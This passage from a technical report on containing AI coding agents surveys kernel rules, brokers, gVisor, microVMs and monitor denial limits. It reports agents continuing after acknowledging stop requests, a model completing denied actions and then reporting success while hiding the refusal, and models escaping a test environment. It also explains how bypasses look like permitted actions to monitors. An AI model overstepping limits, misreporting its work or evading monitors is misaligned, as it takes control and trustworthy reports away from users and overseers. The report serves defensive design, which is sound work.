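An agent may also understand a request to stop and continue anyway. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a standard notice that servers use to ask automated agents to withdraw. Four of the five models, all now old, withdrew in 55% to 100% of runs when they received the notice on arrival. Requests to stop in the middle of a task were less effective. Two OpenAI models continued in all 40 runs, including 20 in which they had acknowledged the request, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80%. A harness programmed to end the run when it detected the notice did so in all 120 runs.

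### Can monitoring catch the rest?

Monitoring helps most by limiting the number of attempts. When Anthropic's auto mode denies an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it not to work around the block. After three consecutive denials or 20 in total, it stops the agent and turns to the user. If each attempt has the illustrative 1% chance of success, a limit of 20 failed attempts would hold the risk to about 18%, however long the session lasted. For its own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an aggressive attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

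These limits count only the attempts that a monitor recognizes. An attempt that gets through a naming gap looks like any other permitted action, so the log shows a denial followed by a success. In one of Lian and colleagues' tests, a model completed a denied action in 9 of 10 runs after receiving a suggestion, and each time it reported success to the user without mentioning the refusal. To catch this, a monitor would have had to work out that the permitted action had the same effect as the denied one.

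A second model can attempt that judgment, but it may draw the distinction as poorly as the agent does. Lian and colleagues had a small, old model review every call that followed a failure. Bypasses of high-risk denials fell to 7%, but recovery from faults fell from 83% to 9%, because the reviewer blocked nearly as many calls after a fault as after a denial. Anthropic's classifier is much more discriminating. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but it missed 17% of the overeager actions in the test described earlier. Those misses probably aren't independent, since most of the ones Anthropic examined came from the same mistake about the user's consent. If they were, three varied attempts would get at least one action past the classifier 43% of the time. The classifier would probably block other kinds of action again if the agent repeated them.

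Repairing a classifier doesn't eliminate a class of failure. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic attacks that had succeeded against its classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier and had it tested on new attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught.

A tighter limit that ended every run at the first denial would have stopped a third of Davidovich and colleagues' trials under the strictest policy, all of them on ordinary tasks. This result supports the approach of *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents that treats denials as a normal part of operation.

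## Designs that put enforcement where it cannot be skipped

Limiting an agent's attempts makes it less likely to encounter a gap, but it is better to use a boundary that doesn't have the gap. Watson regarded the race conditions in system call wrappers as a systemic flaw and concluded that designers had to rethink how security extensions attach to an operating system.

In designs that contain the program, something it can't alter closes every route to a protected resource except one that has a check on it. A user-space process can then safely decide the policy. Even code in the program's own memory can help carry requests to the checker, because a program that bypasses that code only reaches a closed route. Command wrappers and preloaded libraries lack this protection because they leave the ordinary route open.

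Suppose a coding agent writes and runs a script. The script opens a notes file in the project directory, which the user permits. It then tries to open a file the user wants to keep from the agent, the user's private SSH key, which would let its holder log in to other machines.

### Checks inside the kernel

The most direct design puts the check where the kernel grants access. Linux does this at its security module hooks, which monitors can also use to record access attempts. After the kernel finds the file a script requested, an active security module can refuse access, and the script gets an error code.

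Landlock is one of these modules. Any process can use it to restrict itself, even without administrative privileges, and the restrictions add to the system's existing access controls (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). A harness can start a child process that gives up access to everything except the project and the system's libraries before running the agent's command. The command and all its descendants keep the restriction.

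The script can then read the notes but not the key. The result is the same with an absolute path, another programming language or a build tool, because all of them rely on the kernel to open the file. This closes the naming gaps and the gap left by indirect execution through any program the agent starts.

Landlock restricts only the kinds of access it has rules for. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the rules first covered files and later TCP ports, signals and one kind of local socket, but did not cover UDP as of May 2026. Designers therefore usually add a seccomp filter that refuses whole categories of system call. Neither mechanism solves Roy's problem with the compiler or restricts services that were already running.

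### A broker that opens files for the program

A broker can apply a more flexible policy because it is an ordinary process. Janus had such a process too, but it only approved requests and left the kernel to carry them out. In the successor that Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, built, the approving process also opens the file, and the confined program has no right to open files at all. The script's request goes through these steps:

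1. The script makes the system call for opening a file. A small kernel module stops the call and returns control to a library in the script's own memory.
2. The library turns the call into a message and sends it to the broker over a local socket.
3. The broker checks the policy. It opens the notes itself and passes the file descriptor back to the script. For the key, it returns an error.
4. The script reads the notes through the descriptor without further involvement from the broker.

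As with the library for safe file access that Garfinkel proposed earlier, a hostile program gains nothing by bypassing this library, because the kernel module blocks direct requests. So an operator doesn't have to trust any of this library's 1,000 lines.

The kernel module has about 200 lines, compared with 1,400 for the rebuilt Janus, and took a few days to write instead of many weeks. Its small size matters because a bug does more damage in the kernel than in the broker. Small code can still be insecure, though. Garfinkel and colleagues note that Linux's tracing facility had serious vulnerabilities in two successive kernel series, even though it had fewer than 300 lines and experienced maintainers.

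Most races disappear because the broker checks and uses its own copy of the file name, which the script's other threads can't reach. Links in the file system are still shared, so a broker that opens files unsafely would have the same link races as any other program. But only the broker has to open files safely, whereas a monitor like Janus depended on the behavior of every program it confined. On current Linux systems, `openat2()` makes it easier for the broker to avoid link races.

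A broker with more permissions than its clients could become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Ostia's broker reduces this risk by taking on the client's user identity before each operation, so the kernel's normal access rules still apply. The broker must also track the client's working directory. Janus made mistakes by relying on records of this kind, but in Ostia a mismatch with the kernel's state is harmless because the broker uses its own record to perform the lookup. For an operation on an existing socket, the client passes the socket itself to the broker, which can query its properties directly.

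These extra steps take time. On a laptop of the period, opening a file took 3.92 microseconds normally, 20.42 under the rebuilt Janus and 31.16 under Ostia. The effect on a whole task depended on how many files it opened:

| Task | Slowdown under the rebuilt Janus | Slowdown under Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| Serving 5,000 web pages | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Decompressing a large file | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Encoding audio | 0.2% | 0.0% |
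| Unpacking and compiling a small program | 8.1% | 24.5% |

Garfinkel and colleagues called the build a "pathological example" and thought the overhead tolerable because people seldom build untrusted software. A coding agent builds and tests software all day, so it would often face overhead close to this worst case. Ostia handled parallel work well. When 100 processes shared the job of opening and closing a million files, Ostia took about 32 seconds, almost the same as with one process. The rebuilt Janus went from 21 seconds with one process to 376 with 100, because a single monitor handled every request in turn.

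### A second kernel in user space

Ostia's broker handles only sensitive requests, so the program still makes other system calls directly to the host's kernel. Landlock leaves even more of these direct calls available. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, write that a program confined this way is "only one system call away from host compromise", because a flaw in the kernel code behind any permitted call could let it take over the machine.

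gVisor puts another kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary user-space process. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors, and reimplemented Linux's system calls, file systems, memory management and networking. If the script asks for its process number, for instance, the Sentry supplies one from its own table, and the host's kernel receives no request at all.

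When the script tries to open the notes, gVisor diverts the call to the Sentry. In the standard arrangement, the Sentry can't open host files either, so it sends the request to a companion process called the Gofer, which opens the file and returns a descriptor. The request for the SSH key fails because the operator never made the key's directory available to the sandbox.

gVisor's Sentry, a user-space process, intercepts every system call and is the best counterexample to the idea that user-space interposition can never contain a program. gVisor's *Security Model* contrasts it with a sandbox built on Linux's tracing facility, which lets the program complete an approved call in the host's kernel and so leaves room for races and attacks on kernel flaws. The Sentry never lets the original call continue, but carries out the operation itself and returns the result. This also avoids the "continue"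 response that makes seccomp notification unsafe for security decisions.

The Sentry can contain a program only if the program cannot bypass it. By default, gVisor uses the host kernel's seccomp mechanism to intercept the program's system calls, but it can use the processor's virtualization hardware instead. Both methods intercept the system call itself, so they also catch calls from code that the script has just generated. The Sentry runs under its own tight restrictions, which in the usual configuration stop it from starting host programs or making host network connections. An attacker who takes control of the Sentry still has to defeat the host kernel, which shares no code with it.

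gVisor replaces too much of Linux for anyone to verify it completely, so it doesn't meet Anderson's third requirement. Its developers compensate by using a memory-safe language, running automated tests continuously and adding a second layer of restrictions. Programs can't use Linux features that the Sentry doesn't implement, and programs that make many system calls can run more slowly.

### Virtual machines

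A virtual machine gives the script a complete guest operating system with its own kernel and virtual disk. The guest kernel handles the request for the notes, which the user has made available by sharing or copying the project. The key isn't on the virtual disk, so no rule is needed to protect it. The guest can affect the host only through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and the processor enforces that separation.

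gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation but object to their cost, since each one has to boot a kernel and reserve memory. They also warn that virtualization hardware doesn't make a system secure by itself. Hypervisors include code that imitates disks and network cards, which can be more complex than a system call and often runs on the host without a sandbox. The developers are defending a rival design, but the warning is sound, because an attacker inside the guest will look for flaws in exactly that code.

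A microVM has less overhead than a full virtual machine because it runs a stripped-down kernel with few virtual devices. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Amazon uses microVMs to run customers' code in its cloud, and that several companies that rent out sandboxes for AI agents also use them.

### Sandlock and SideKernel

Sandlock, built for developers who run agents on their own Linux machines, combines kernel rules with a supervisor process. Wang and Zheng designed it to enforce each part of the policy at the earliest point that can decide it reliably. The list of readable directories is known before the script starts, so Landlock blocks access to the SSH key without involving another process. A rule about network hosts depends on the address the script supplies, so a seccomp filter pauses the call and passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor reads the address once, checks that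 copy and makes the connection itself with a duplicate of the script's socket. If neither layer can decide without a race condition, Sandlock denies the request.

Starting a program doesn't fit this scheme or Ostia's, because a process has to replace itself and no broker can do that for it. Ostia added a special call to its kernel module for this. Sandlock lets the kernel carry out the original request. If the policy depends on the request's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them, and it refuses the request if it can't freeze them.

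The supervisor can also tighten the policy while a task is running. Installing packages needs the network, but the tests that follow may not, so a developer can have Sandlock cut off the network when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn that recognizing a program by its arguments is "not a containment boundary", for the same reasons that command denylists fail. If Sandlock doesn't recognize the test program, the tests run with the wider permissions of the installation stage, but the kernel still enforces the limits of that stage.

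On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time, while the same command took about 44 times as long in Docker, a common container system. The data store Redis ran at normal speed. Sending network messages through the supervisor raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. This delay would hardly matter to an agent that waits a second for each reply from its model.

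There is much less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of what the sandbox should allow and refuse, and all ten passed, but they report no attempt by an outside attacker. They exclude kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Sandlock's memory limit, for example, suits buggy programs better than hostile ones. They recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers on one machine.

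SideKernel is a microVM for running coding agents on a Mac. One command starts a small Linux system with the current directory shared. Everything else on the Mac, including the SSH key, stays outside the virtual machine unless the agent asks for a particular file and the user approves the request in a window on the host. A proxy on the host adds the agent's login credentials to its requests, so the credentials don't have to be stored in the virtual machine.

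Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests of features, such as whether an installed package survives a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests. The tests show whether a feature exists but don't measure speed or resistance to attack. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

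The shared directory is a deliberate weakness, since the agent can read, change or destroy anything in it. The user can block all outside connections except those to the model's service, but SideKernel doesn't yet support a list of other permitted destinations. If the agent needs to download packages, the user has to give it access to the whole internet.

### What eleven coding agents ship with

Most of these techniques are available to any developer of a coding agent, but many don't use them. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven agents as it stood in July 2026, using a circulated copy in the case of Claude Code. They found large differences in isolation:

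| Isolation included | Agents |
|---|---|
| Operating system sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Operating system sandbox that the user has to turn on | Claude Code |
| Containers and remote workspaces | OpenHands |
| A choice of places to run commands, some of them isolated | Hermes, Mini-SWE-Agent |
| None | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi |

Hermes belongs partly in the last row because it adds no isolation when it runs commands directly on the user's machine. The count doesn't measure how many people each choice affects. Users can also run any of these agents inside their own sandbox.

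Project size doesn't explain the differences. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, yet neither includes an operating system sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues say such a sandbox takes several thousand lines, but the developers of these two agents focused on examining commands and text instead. For example, OpenCode parses each shell command to identify the files it touches. Parsing is more careful than matching the raw text, but the check still happens before the command runs.

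Pi's developers left out a sandbox because, they argue, a partial one inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". They leave isolation to optional extensions. They are right about in-process checks, but this is a poor reason to run without any boundary by default, because a new user who installs nothing extra gets an agent with all of their permissions.

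Codex's sandbox also makes the project directories that hold version control data and the agent's own settings read-only, even when the agent may write to the rest of the project. This closes part of the gap that Commey's tests exposed, in which an agent writes a file that a trusted program later acts on.

### Why people go without a sandbox

Prasakis also surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38%) were using a separate isolation environment, another 7 had stopped, and 35 had never tried one. Prasakis found respondents through personal contacts and university groups, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so use of these environments among developers in general is probably lower. The others weren't necessarily running agents without protection, because 7 of the 35 who had never tried a separate environment said their agent's built-in sandbox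 was sufficient.

Among those 35, the most common explanation was that they had never considered it (21 people). Only 4 had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. Difficulty mattered more to the 33 people who had experience with one. Eight of them had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. These complaints follow from isolation itself, which cuts the sandbox off from the user's files, tools and network. Developers can hide some of the inconvenience, as SideKernel does, but each convenience reopens a route to those resources.

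Startup time also matters because agents run many short commands. Wang and Zheng list startup times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a widely used microVM, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrative privileges. Keeping one sandbox open for a whole session avoids most of this delay, but then every command shares the same files and permissions.

Compatibility is harder to judge. Python, Node and two common tools for building and testing ran under Sandlock without changes once Wang and Zheng had given each one access to its temporary directories. They haven't studied less common tools. SideKernel runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test a native Mac application.

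### What can still get through

All of these designs depend on code that may have flaws. Landlock and Sandlock rely on the host's kernel, gVisor adds the Sentry, and a virtual machine relies on its hypervisor. AI models can exploit such flaws as well as human attackers can: OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July through a software flaw of this general kind. A second layer helps if it fails for different reasons from the first, which is why gVisor's developers stress that their two kernels share no code. None of the designs does much about side channels in the processor, because the confined program still runs on the same hardware.

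Misconfiguration may be the more common problem, and it caused all four incidents that Anthropic found in its own evaluations. gVisor's developers say that kernel filters need careful tailoring to each program, and that a filter loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. gVisor's own command for quick tests gives the sandbox read access to the host's entire file system by default. The developers recommend a different setup for testing security, but someone who tried only the quick command could easily misjudge what gVisor protects. Sandlock avoids one such error by not running if the kernel is too old to enforce all of its rules, instead of applying a weaker policy.

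The last risk is harm through access the user meant to grant, including leaks through what Lampson called legitimate channels. An allowed network address may serve many sites, some of them an attacker's. Sandlock can restrict web requests by type, host and path, but it can do this for encrypted traffic only if the confined programs trust a special certificate that lets it read what they send.

Splitting a task into stages limits the damage further. In Sandlock, the pipeline's author can let one stage read private data without network access and pipe its output to another stage that has the network but can't open the data. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock doesn't control what goes through the pipe, so a compromised first stage can still put private data or misleading instructions into its output. The pipeline's author also has to choose a sensible split, and some tasks need private data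 and the network together.

### Where interposition is still useful

A sandbox leaves the project directory open because the agent has to work there, so it can't stop the agent from deleting the project by mistake. A check on commands can help. Hermes, for example, refuses commands that match any of twelve disastrous patterns, such as formatting a disk, even when the user has turned off approvals. These patterns can't cover every way to destroy data, but they can catch the usual ones. Hermes normally skips its checks for dangerous commands when they run in a container, but applies the checks if the container has access to a directory on the host. This is sensible because the checks matter most for files the container doesn't protect.

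Interposers can also make mistakes reversible without having to recognize dangerous commands in advance. OpenCode takes a snapshot of the project before and after each step, so the user can return to an earlier state. Sandlock can hold back all of a program's file changes until the program finishes, then let the user keep or discard them.

When a kernel rule blocks a request, the agent usually gets only an error code, which looks much like an ordinary fault. Experiments by Lian and colleagues suggest that this encourages the agent to try something else. A harness that checks the same rules can stop the request earlier and explain, for example, that the file is outside the project and only the user can grant access. The explanation helps only if it matches what the kernel enforces, so it is best to generate both from one policy, as ZTAC does. If the harness misses a request, the kernel still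 blocks it, and the agent gets a less helpful message.

The same combination improves logging. The harness can record which instruction led to a command, information the kernel doesn't have, while a broker can record the file it actually opened. A broker that logs its own copy of the request also avoids the false records that Watson produced. The agent shouldn't have write access to either log, because it could use that access to remove records of refused requests.
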